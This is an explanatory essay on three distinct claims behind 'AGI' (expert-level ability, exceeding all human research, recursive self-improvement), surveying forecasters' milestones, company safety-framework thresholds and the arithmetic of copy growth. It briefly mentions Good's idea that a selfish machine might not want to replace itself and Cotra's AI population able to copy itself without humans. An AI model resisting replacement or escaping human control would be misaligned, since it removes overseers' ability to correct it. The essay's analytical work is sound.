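# Three stages of advanced AI: expert-level ability, exceeding all human research, and recursive self-improvement

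## Three separate claims behind the word AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI that can do the whole range of mental work people do, rather than one narrow job such as playing chess or planning a route. Companies use the term for a goal and forecasters for a milestone, but they do not agree on what would count as reaching it. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, most people who use the term mean a system with at least human-level competence across many domains. Some have applied it to Gato, a single model that can solve many kinds of task, and others avoid it as too ambiguous.

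People disagree about how capable AI must be to count as AGI, but they also use the word for different kinds of claims. Someone who announces AGI may mean that AI matches human specialists on the tasks of their fields, that AI systems together produce more scientific progress than all human researchers together, or that AI has begun to improve AI, with each improved system better at making the next improvement (recursive self-improvement). The first claim is about ability on tasks, the second is about the total output of a population, and the third is about a change in the rate of progress.

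### What would show each claim to be true

Testing whether AI is expert-level in a field means giving a system and a group of specialists the same work and having judges compare the results without knowing who produced them. The work should be drawn from what the field does every day, not only from what is easy to mark. If the system's work is as good as the specialists', the claim holds for that field, even if there is only one copy of the system and however much it costs. The claim has to name a field because AI and people have different strengths. AISafety.info expects AI to be far above human level at some important tasks while it is still below it at others.

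Judging whether AI out-produces human science would take evidence from research as a whole over some period, such as a year; no exam could settle it. Counting papers would not work either, because one paper can matter more than a thousand others. A better test is whether losing the AIs would slow research more than losing the human researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who has proposed a set of milestones for automation, uses "parity" for the point where losing the AIs would slow a field more. Her definition is one of several dozen collected in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026). Nobody can remove either group from the whole of science to find out, so any answer will be an estimate.

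Establishing recursive self-improvement requires a series of measurements, because fast progress alone is not enough. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that growth rates normally mean relative growth, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 2 to 4. A quantity that doubles every two years therefore has a constant growth rate, however steep the curve looks. The sign of a strong self-improvement loop would be doublings that come closer together. Even then, an observer would have to account for new chips and staff, because a company that buys and hires faster every year can produce the same curve without any help from its AI.

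### How developers train, run and copy AI

These systems are models, which are very large sets of numbers called weights. Computer chips use the weights to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights by training, a long computation in which they feed the model large amounts of text or other data and adjust the weights until its outputs improve. Running the finished model is called inference, and it is a separate expense that recurs with every task.

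The finished weights are a computer file, so making a second copy of a model takes only as long as copying that file, whereas a second human expert takes decades to raise and educate. Running the copy requires chips, which developers tend to have already. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that the chips used to train a large model can afterwards run a great many copies of it at once. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the number in the millions. This is why it feels natural to go from imagining one artificial expert to imagining a great many.

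Better software gets more performance from the same chips. Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little computation it takes to reach a given level of performance. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed to train a program to match AlexNet, a 2012 program for recognising objects in photographs, has since fallen by a factor of about three each year. Tripling efficiency has roughly the same effect as tripling the number of chips, so researchers multiply the two and call the product effective compute. The paper puts the yearly growth factors over the past decade at 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for efficiency. Their product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10.

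Growth of that kind does not require a loop, since human engineers with growing budgets could keep each of those factors constant. With a loop, the factors themselves would rise, perhaps soonest in algorithmic efficiency, because an AI can find a better training method without waiting for anyone to build a factory.

### Why no claim entails another

An AI system could match experts on any test and still add very little to the world's research if each answer takes too much computation. Suppose a model can match a good chemist, but only by working through a very long chain of reasoning on every problem. Developers can often improve a model's ability this way, by using more computation per answer instead of a larger training run. If each answer takes a hundred times as much computation, the same chips can run only one hundredth as many copies, or ten thousand instead of a million. Forethought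 raises the possibility of an initial period in which human-level systems exist but cost more than the equivalent human labour. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* likewise connects high running costs with fewer copies and a more expensive first human-level AI.

It is just as easy to imagine AI exceeding all human research without recursive self-improvement. Developers might stop work on AI, freeze one model, and set a hundred million copies of it to work on materials, medicine and mathematics. Those copies could produce more science than humans do, even though next year's copies would be no more capable than this year's. Cunningham reports that the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek draw a similar distinction for the whole economy, between automating production, which lets machines self-replicate, and automating research and development, which lets them self-improve.

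A loop could also speed up AI research without speeding up other sciences as much. An idea for a better training method can be coded, tested and scored inside a data centre, whereas cell biologists have to wait for cells to divide and clinical researchers have to wait for patients. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, seems to distinguish progress in AI research from progress in other sciences. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he addressed whether anyone would need AI companies once AI builds itself, and answered that companies would steer the technology towards fields where "it's really, really, really hard to make progress, like cancer research".

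Nor does a loop have to begin with an expert. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, notes that a system far below human level would do, provided it could improve itself or design something better. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 for the board game Go, is a narrow illustration. Forethought describes the procedure:

1. A model looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who is winning.
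2. A search program consults the model thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which makes a stronger and much slower player.
3. This slow player plays 25,000 games against itself.
4. Training then adjusts the model to predict the slow player's choices and the results of the games, and the cycle starts again with a better model.

Each round made the next round's games better. But the loop improved only a Go player, and the training method its human designers had created did not change.

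Chalmers also describes the opposite case, expert-level AI without recursive self-improvement. If engineers reached human-level AI by simulating a human brain in full detail, a more accurate simulation would not be more intelligent. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems, and he thinks machine learning is probably extendible. But that is a premise about the method, and building an expert-level system would not prove it.

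The three stages can still be causally linked. Cheap expert-level AI researchers would obviously help start a self-improvement loop, and a loop that raised algorithmic efficiency would make copies of those researchers cheaper to run. But each link depends on facts about costs, hardware or the field in question, and those facts have to be established.

### How the claims came to be joined

People ran these claims together before the word AGI existed. In two short paragraphs of *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) had an artificial Newton, a machine that designs its successor, and machines overtaking human scientists all arrive together. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, engineers could reach a human baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better"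 for a small percentage more. Once they had schooled this machine and shown it how it was built, they could have it work on plans for a bigger and much more economical successor. Good expected "an explosive development in science" to follow, in which human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

One of the book's editors was less sure, and added a note in brackets. He wrote that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them, and that human scientists might get clues from experiences that can't be translated into machine language. His example, psychical research, now looks weak, but his reservation applies to any field where progress is limited by something other than thinking.

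The shorter, famous form of Good's argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

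Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, including the design of AI, so the question of whether a machine that equals chemists or lawyers can also build machines doesn't arise. But the definition compares the machine with any one person, while large organisations build AI, and a machine could surpass the best individual designer without surpassing the whole field. "Even better" also doesn't specify how much better the next machine would be, or how long it would take to design. A machine that took thirty years to produce a successor one per cent more able would satisfy Good's premise, but that improvement would be too small and slow to be called an explosion.

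Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. He uses AI for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban, or disinclination. Good raised the last possibility in 1962, when he remarked that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself.

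The intelligence explosion happens in the move from AI+ to AI++, which depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Let δ be the ratio between the intelligence of the first AI+ and that of its creators. If the thesis holds, every generation can exceed the one before by at least the same ratio, and after n generations intelligence has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. With steps of 10 per cent, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If each gain is instead half the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. The induction does not establish how quickly this happens, so to conclude that superintelligence comes soon, Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ would run on much faster hardware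 than the human brain.

Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that Turing's advantage in design ability over an average person was fairly small, yet it was enough for him to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it cannot show that the ratio holds over many generations. He also thinks the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both objections seem to remove the evidence for the thesis, but they do not show that it is false.

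Chalmers answers the second point by restating the argument without the word intelligence. His version applies to any capacity G such that more of G brings proportionately more ability to create systems with G. Programming ability might be one. This avoids the slip, because G can simply be skill at building AI. But most of what people care about, such as curing diseases, is some other capacity H, and G could explode while H hardly changes. Chalmers expects G and H to be correlated enough to make the explosion interesting, but he calls the extent of the correlation a substantive open question, which Good's single step had hidden.

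Chalmers's paper mentions a growing population of AI systems only in a footnote, where he credits Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, with discussing a "population explosion" of artificial AI researchers in 1985. The single step still appears in popular writing. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* moves from flexible, humanlike reasoning to systems that upgrade themselves, then to superhuman performance, and discusses little in between except how short the leap might be.

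### Two meanings of recursive self-improvement

The term "recursive self-improvement" is itself ambiguous. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They treat compounding efficiency gains at AI companies, with people still setting the research directions and judging the results, as a separate scenario. In his newsletter *Import AI 460*, published the same month, Clark (2026) applies the term to both scenarios, calling the autonomous one the "maximalist" version and describing the "more prosaic version" as "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves".

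Full autonomy means that AI does the work without people. One could test for it by removing the people and seeing whether a better successor still appears. Compounding means that each gain makes the next one come sooner. Chalmers quotes an old thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that illustrates this. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of designers' work, and the designers are programs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Chalmers notes that physical limits would stop the process long before that. The gains in speed compound even though the designers never become cleverer.

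Full autonomy and compounding gains can each occur without the other. If an AI designs its successor alone, with successive gains of 10 per cent, 5 per cent and 2.5 per cent, the process is fully autonomous but soon stalls. Gains may still compound at a company whose researchers choose every project, if AI helps them build better AI and the better AI helps them more. A laboratory that doubles its pace by adopting a coding tool and then stays at that pace has made a one-off gain, which does not count as compounding. Genewein and colleagues would include modest mechanisms in recursive self-improvement, such as AI that selects or writes better training data for the next model, though they expect the largest effects from full automation.

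The reason to expect that is an argument about bottlenecks, which Thorstad uses against the whole idea of an explosion. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. If people in a prosaic loop still spent a tenth of the original time choosing experiments and checking results, the loop could likewise become at most ten times faster, and that limit would rise only as AI took over some of their work.

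## Definitions of the steps between the stages

People use the word AGI for different claims, so forecasters and AI companies have proposed more precise milestones. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra estimates that people who expect powerful AI within a few years can double or triple their median forecast by changing the definition. Some milestones compare an AI with people on a set of tasks. Others depend on how much an industry would lose without its people, or on how fast AI is improving.

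### From the median person to a whole research field

In *Levels of AGI* (2024), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade AI against the adult population. An emerging AGI is about as good as an unskilled person. A competent one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an expert one the 90th, and a virtuoso one the 99th. A superhuman one outperforms everyone. A system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to count as general, so a chess program that beats every human player is superhuman but narrow. The levels depend only on ability, not on how many copies can run or what they cost.

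Genewein and colleagues, also mostly at Google DeepMind, use AGI for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the competent level. They expect the first such AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already outdo people at many things.

Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence (ASI) much higher. An ASI must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. For a group of 20,000 experts, that means matching 200,000 person-years of work in about a year. Morris and colleagues' top level compares the AI with individuals, but Genewein and colleagues use groups because one ASI might itself consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

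The imagined experts may use only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Without a limit like this, the standard would keep rising as better tools let people do more. In the extreme case, the experts could spend their ten years building an ASI and then have it solve the problem.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system counts as ASI if it does virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. They reject it because it could set a much higher threshold, since people with strong AI tools may keep adding something long after AI has surpassed them. They also object that it encourages the mistaken view that people would have no role left, when someone still has to direct the system towards results that people find useful.

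A system that matches but doesn't exceed human experts across a broad range of tasks falls between these definitions of AGI and ASI. Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they don't name it separately. Under their definitions, announcing AGI therefore means claiming less than expert-level AI, and announcing ASI means claiming much more. They define ASI by ability on one problem at a time, so whether an ASI would exceed all human research depends on how many problems it could work on at once.

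OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition is also about ability, and people can disagree about what counts as "most". Early in 2026, Planned Obsolescence described one such dispute. The writer Dean Ball had argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met this definition, but Cotra disagreed because the model still could not do some useful mental work, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

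### Removing the people or removing the machines

Cotra defines her own milestones by what a sector could produce without its people or its AIs, rather than by comparing their abilities. She starts from the fact that no major sector of the economy has ever been able to run without people. Tractors and combine harvesters do much of the work on a modern farm, but they would stand idle without people. "Adequacy" is the first point at which machines alone could produce anything at all in a sector. At "parity", losing the AIs would slow the sector more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only slows the computer down.

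The shares of a sector's output that people and AIs contribute add up to more than 100 per cent when each makes the other more productive, if a group's contribution is measured by how much output would fall without it. Let Y be output with both, H output with people alone, and A output with AIs alone. Removing the people reduces output by a share 1 − A/Y, and removing the AIs reduces it by 1 − H/Y. The two losses add up to 2 − (A + H)/Y, which equals 100 per cent only if A + H = Y, so that neither group helps or hinders the other. On the farm, removing the people reduces output by 100 per cent. Cotra thinks removing the machinery would reduce it by well over 90 per cent, so by her estimate the losses add up to more than 190 per cent.

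In these terms her milestones are:

- Adequacy: A is greater than zero.
- Parity: A is greater than H.
- Supremacy: A is greater than Y.

Parity therefore cannot come before adequacy. Supremacy cannot come before parity either, unless AI tools make people less productive. But the definitions set no minimum gap between milestones, so a sector could in principle pass two at once.

Earlier in 2026 Cotra had defined the full automation of AI research differently, as the point at which the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25 per cent of its rate of progress (A is more than 0.75Y). She describes this as somewhat beyond parity. That is true whenever the loss from removing the people and the loss from removing the AIs add up to at least 100 per cent, but they can add up to less. Suppose a shortage of chips limits a laboratory to 100 units of progress a year,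 and people alone could achieve 90 and AIs alone 80. The laboratory would pass Cotra's test, because removing the people would slow progress by only 20 per cent, but it would not have reached parity, because removing the AIs would slow progress by even less, 10 per cent.

Adequacy may be the hardest of these milestones to observe. In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached it, and that agents working without humans would get stuck within weeks. But she allowed that tens of thousands of agents, writing a lot of bad code, might make slight progress over several years. Companies are unlikely to test this, because they have no reason to hand their research to AIs that can barely do it.

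She applies the three milestones to two sectors, AI research and AI production. Production covers chips, the factories that make them, the makers of factory equipment, and power plants. Adequacy in AI research is close to the autonomous sense of recursive self-improvement, since AIs that can make progress on their own can eventually produce a better successor. The production milestones concern replication. She expects them later because they require AIs to master mining, electrical engineering and controlling robots. She also thinks supremacy in production would entail supremacy in practically any physical task whose success an outsider could check.

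In the earlier article, Cotra proposed a related milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AIs, chips, robots and power supplies that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Reaching this milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If people still built and repaired all the power plants, a very capable AI population might fall short only because nobody had given it enough robots.

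### From automated coding to automated science

Holden Karnofsky's 2021 milestone covers research in general. Cunningham's collection lists it as PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA is one AI system, or several together, that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It comes closest to the claim that AI exceeds all human research, but if running costs allowed only a few copies, PASTA could exist while people still produced most of the world's research.

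Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation) more narrowly, as AI that can substitute for any remote research worker at a company at the forefront of AI. The definition does not cover chemistry, or even chip factories. Eth and Davidson hypothesize that ASARA would set off a runaway loop, but that is not part of the definition, so a company could have ASARA without such a loop following.

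In a paper with Tom Houlden, Davidson used the same acronym for a much more demanding standard, in which AI can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that means 30,000 AIs doing 900,000 years of thinking per year. A company could easily have ASARA by the first definition and still be far from having it by the second.

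The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, largely avoids the word AGI and uses a series of milestones instead. AI Futures (2025) begins with the automated coder, which can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The exact test compares AIs working without human coders, using 5 per cent of the company's chips, to human coders working without AIs. This is roughly what Cotra calls parity, but for coding alone.

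The next step is the superhuman AI researcher, which must also have taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Its taste must match that of a staff in which every researcher is as skilled as the best one, and it may use only 1 per cent of the chips for this. The group's earlier definition of the term required AIs that were 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous than the best researchers. The new definition drops that requirement, so forecasts that use the two definitions are about different events.

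A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. AI Futures measures these leads in standard deviations. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI must be 9 above it. In a normal distribution, fewer than one person in a billion billion would score that high, so the group imagines drawing researchers from parallel Earths.

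Two further milestones concern work in general. A top-human-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It must be able to automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources. It need not do all these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them at once using half the country's AI chips. The definition therefore describes expert-level AI with a rough limit on computing power. It does not strictly entail automated AI research, because AI researchers hold far fewer than 5 per cent of remote jobs and could all be among the exceptions.

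AI Futures requires an ASI to do the same jobs and to exceed the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional. This definition compares ASI with individuals, unlike that of Genewein and colleagues, so an AI could be superintelligent under one definition but not the other.

### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

AI companies have written milestones into their safety frameworks, the voluntary documents in which they say which capabilities would call for stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. There are two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research:

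1. Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
2. Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier pace, and the automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change.

Anthropic measures the doubling against two baselines, the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. The new pace must be double both. Gains explained by more staff or more chips don't count. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues, so a single jump to a higher but steady pace would not qualify.

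Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a company moving at double speed would have to multiply it by 81 in one year, not 18. Anthropic clarified in an April 2026 revision that it meant doubling the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. If AI lets every researcher write twice as many experiments but the chips can run only as many as before, productivity doubles but progress may hardly change.

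A year earlier, Anthropic had used two levels, one for AI that could fully automate entry-level research work and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. The current threshold has no entry-level step, though Anthropic says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a lower and a higher level for self-improvement. A model reached the lower level if it helped OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The higher level required either a superhuman research scientist or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had one level for AI that had pushed progress substantially beyond historical rates and another for AI that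 could do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Both companies revise their frameworks from time to time.

Anthropic's figure is a doubling, OpenAI's was a factor of five, and Google DeepMind gave none. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic amended its share prospectus to say that it had met its own threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain, and that the model did not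 seem close to being able to replace its research staff. The two statements are compatible because an expected doubling is enough to meet the threshold.

Outsiders had reached similar conclusions by other methods. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had seen non-public data, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold then. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had not taken part in its investigation, thought Anthropic had already crossed it by early November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Because the calculated speed-up is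 so close to two, the verdict depends on the choice of baseline, a doubt that a threshold of five would have avoided.

### One invented company under each definition

A hypothetical AI company, Halden, has models that gain 100 points a year on an index of overall capability. Its staff would gain 40 points a year without the AIs, and the AIs would gain 55 without the staff. Losing the AIs would therefore reduce Halden's progress by 60 per cent and losing the staff would reduce it by 45 per cent, which add up to 105 per cent. Before AI helped much, Halden's best sustained pace was 45 points a year. Over the past three half-years, its annual pace has been 60, then 80, then 100 points, while its staff and chips have grown no faster than before.

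The AIs can do all of Halden's coding on 5 per cent of its chips, but they choose experiments only about as well as its median researcher. They match the median person on most mental tasks, and they could take over 40 per cent of remote jobs. If they vanished, the world's research would slow by 3 per cent.

| Milestone | Kind of claim | What decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI as the median person | Ability | Matches the median person on most mental tasks | Pass |
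| Top-expert-dominating AI | Ability | 40% of remote jobs, where the test needs 95% | Fail |
| ASI, in either definition | Ability | Not yet at expert level in most jobs | Fail |
| PASTA | Research output | Cannot do all the work of science | Fail |
| Parity in all research | Research output | Losing the AIs costs the world only 3% | Fail |
| Adequacy in AI research | Self-improvement | AIs alone gain 55 points, more than zero | Pass |
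| Parity in AI research | Self-improvement | 55 points against 40 for staff alone | Pass |
| Cotra's 25% test | Self-improvement | Losing the staff costs 45% | Fail |
| Supremacy in AI research | Self-improvement | 55 points is less than 100 | Fail |
| Automated coder | Self-improvement | All coding on 5% of the chips | Pass |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Self-improvement | Only median taste in experiments | Fail |
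| ASARA, in either definition | Self-improvement | Cannot replace the best researchers | Fail |
| Anthropic's replacement test | Self-improvement | Progress would fall without the staff | Fail |
| Anthropic's doubling test | Self-improvement | 100 is 2.2 times the old best of 45, and rising | Pass |
| OpenAI's higher level (2025) | Self-improvement | 2.2 times is well short of five | Fail |

Halden's AIs are far from expert level in most jobs, and they barely affect the world's research. Even so, its managers could correctly announce AGI under one published definition. They could also truthfully say that recursive self-improvement has begun, since the AIs could produce a better successor on their own and the company's pace is increasing.

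AI can also speed up research without being able to replace researchers, or the reverse. Suppose a second company gains 100 points a year with staff and AIs together, 40 with staff alone, and nothing with AIs alone. If its pace is still rising because of AI, it passes Anthropic's doubling test without reaching adequacy. A third company has replaced all its researchers with AIs at three times the cost, and it gains the same 45 points a year as before. It passes the replacement test, although AI has not sped up its progress.

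### The possible orders of the stages

None of the three claims entails another, so they could in principle become true in any order. Most popular accounts put expert-level AI first. Which stage comes next then depends mainly on running costs and the supply of chips. If expert-level systems are expensive to run, their developers might first use them on AI research to make them cheaper, then run enough copies to exceed all human research. If the systems are cheap from the start but a shortage of chips for experiments holds back AI research, copies working in other sciences could exceed human output before strong recursive self-improvement begins.

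AI could also exceed all human research while specialists in most fields were still better at their jobs. Cotra expects something like this within a single sector, because at parity people would probably still do many important subtasks better. The same could happen across science. Suppose human researchers produce 100 units a year, 10 of them in mathematics and other fields that need only a computer, and AIs then raise those fields' output a hundredfold, to 1,000 units, but can't do anything in the rest. Total output would be 1,090 units, and it would fall to 100 without the AIs but only to 1,000 without the people. AI would have exceeded human research by a wide margin while matching specialists only in fields that used to produce a tenth of the output. This conclusion depends heavily on how much each piece of research counts, and someone who thinks the thousandth theorem is worth much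 less than the first would count fewer than 1,000 units.

In the other orders, recursive self-improvement comes first. In AI Futures' model, AIs automate coding, then the rest of AI research, and pass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks only once they are already improving themselves. Cotra expects a similar sequence. She thinks parity in AI research would give the field the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands, and that the resulting AIs would learn new skills, including physical ones, from far less data. Both accounts depend on AI research being unusually easy to automate. That is plausible for coding, where a computer can check much of the work, but less certain for research taste, which takes longer to test.

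A loop may not need AIs that can do research alone. Genewein and colleagues think the modest kind, in which current models help create their successors' training data, is plausibly already running. Anthropic's November decision also fits a loop that starts early, because the company judged it had met the threshold when its newest released model did not seem close to being able to replace its researchers. But a doubled pace could be a one-off gain, and Cotra extrapolates to superintelligence only if the acceleration compounds.

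If a loop begins this early, the company running it may not notice at first. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and Genewein and colleagues expect the balance between accelerating and slowing forces to be hardest to measure at the beginning. Anthropic warned investors in its late October prospectus that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward. Zinner reports that the company added a week later that this had already happened.

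## The arithmetic of going from one expert to all human researchers

AI could go from matching individual experts to out-producing all human researchers without any self-improvement loop. Human engineers would only need to keep making a given level of ability cheaper to run, while manufacturers kept supplying more chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates how fast this could happen. It defines AI research effort as the research thinking that all AI systems do at a given time, and measures it as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much.

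### Growth of 25 times a year

In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) from a version of GPT-3.5. By early 2025 customers could run a model that did better on a broad test of knowledge for about $0.04, 1/500 of the price. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls to about a tenth each year. They estimate that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year. Developers who used both gains to run more copies of one model could run 10 × 2.5 = 25 times as many copies each year.

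The number of human researchers grows by at most 4 per cent a year. At these rates, total research effort would change little at first and then rise very suddenly. Suppose 100,000 expert-level AIs start work alongside 10 million human researchers. After a year there are 2.5 million AIs, and the total has grown by 28 per cent. After two years there are 62.5 million, and the total is almost six times what it was a year earlier.

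MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25 is probably too low, because developers could also use the computing power to run fewer but cleverer AIs. To show how ability can outweigh numbers, they cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, the strongest player of the time, beat a team of tens of thousands who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. But chess may exaggerate the point, because a chess team has only one move to choose at a time, whereas a research field has thousands of separate problems to share out.

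They also work out a conservative case, in which a shortage of electricity has stopped training runs from growing and AI doesn't speed up its own development. Each year, efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5 and computing power doubles, so the number of AIs grows by a factor of 5.

### The same rates in 2026

The estimate for chips has held up well. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold. A single company's computing power can grow faster than the industry's. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

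The estimate for running costs is less certain, though prices have clearly fallen fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate of 13. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* gives a range of 9 to 900, depending on the test, but the steepest falls were recent and may not last.

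But prices are a poor guide to the number of copies. They fall partly because competition makes companies accept smaller profits, which doesn't let anyone run more copies on the same chips. They also fall because newer chips give more computation per dollar. The 2.5 for computing power already includes that gain, so multiplying 10 by 2.5 counts it twice. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better software alone makes models about 3 times cheaper to run each year, which would give 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 times as many AIs a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate in a footnote that halving a language model's running cost by making it smaller should take a fourfold gain in training efficiency. By that rule, the tenfold yearly gain in effective training compute that they assume would cut running costs by a factor of only about 3.2, close to Genewein and colleagues' estimate.

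All these rates hold ability constant, but companies may prefer to buy more ability. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) tracked prices for tiers of models, in which better models keep replacing old ones. Prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. If useful research always requires the newest and largest models, the number of AI researchers will grow by much less than 25 times a year, although each will be more capable.

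The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent advances come increasingly from giving models more time to think, which makes every use permanently expensive. OpenAI reportedly spent $3,000 just on running its model to get a breakthrough score on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that a new ability is costly at first but quickly becomes cheap. The price data support this for abilities that benchmarks measure, but they are weaker evidence about research, since a small model that matches an older one on a test may still be worse at a project that lasts months.

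### How many years it would take

If the number of AIs starts at N and grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches a target T after ln(T/N) ÷ ln(g) years. Growing from 100,000 AIs to 10 million, about the number of human researchers in the world, is a 100-fold increase. It takes 1.4 years if the number of AIs grows 25-fold a year and 2.9 years if it grows 5-fold. Reaching 8 billion, the number of people alive, requires a further 800-fold increase, which takes another 2.1 or 4.2 years. The table shows how long it takes to reach 10 million from other starting numbers. It leaves out growth in the number of human researchers, which would add a few weeks at most in the middle rows and several months in the slowest case.

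| Expert-level AIs at the start | Years at 25× a year | Years at 7.5× a year | Years at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| 100,000 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 1 million | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer 100,000 only as an illustration. The true number would depend on how many chips each expert needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. If all of them ran AI researchers, there would be 100,000 researchers at 150 H100s each, or about 10 million at one or two each. In the second case, AI would equal human research effort almost as soon as it reached expert level.

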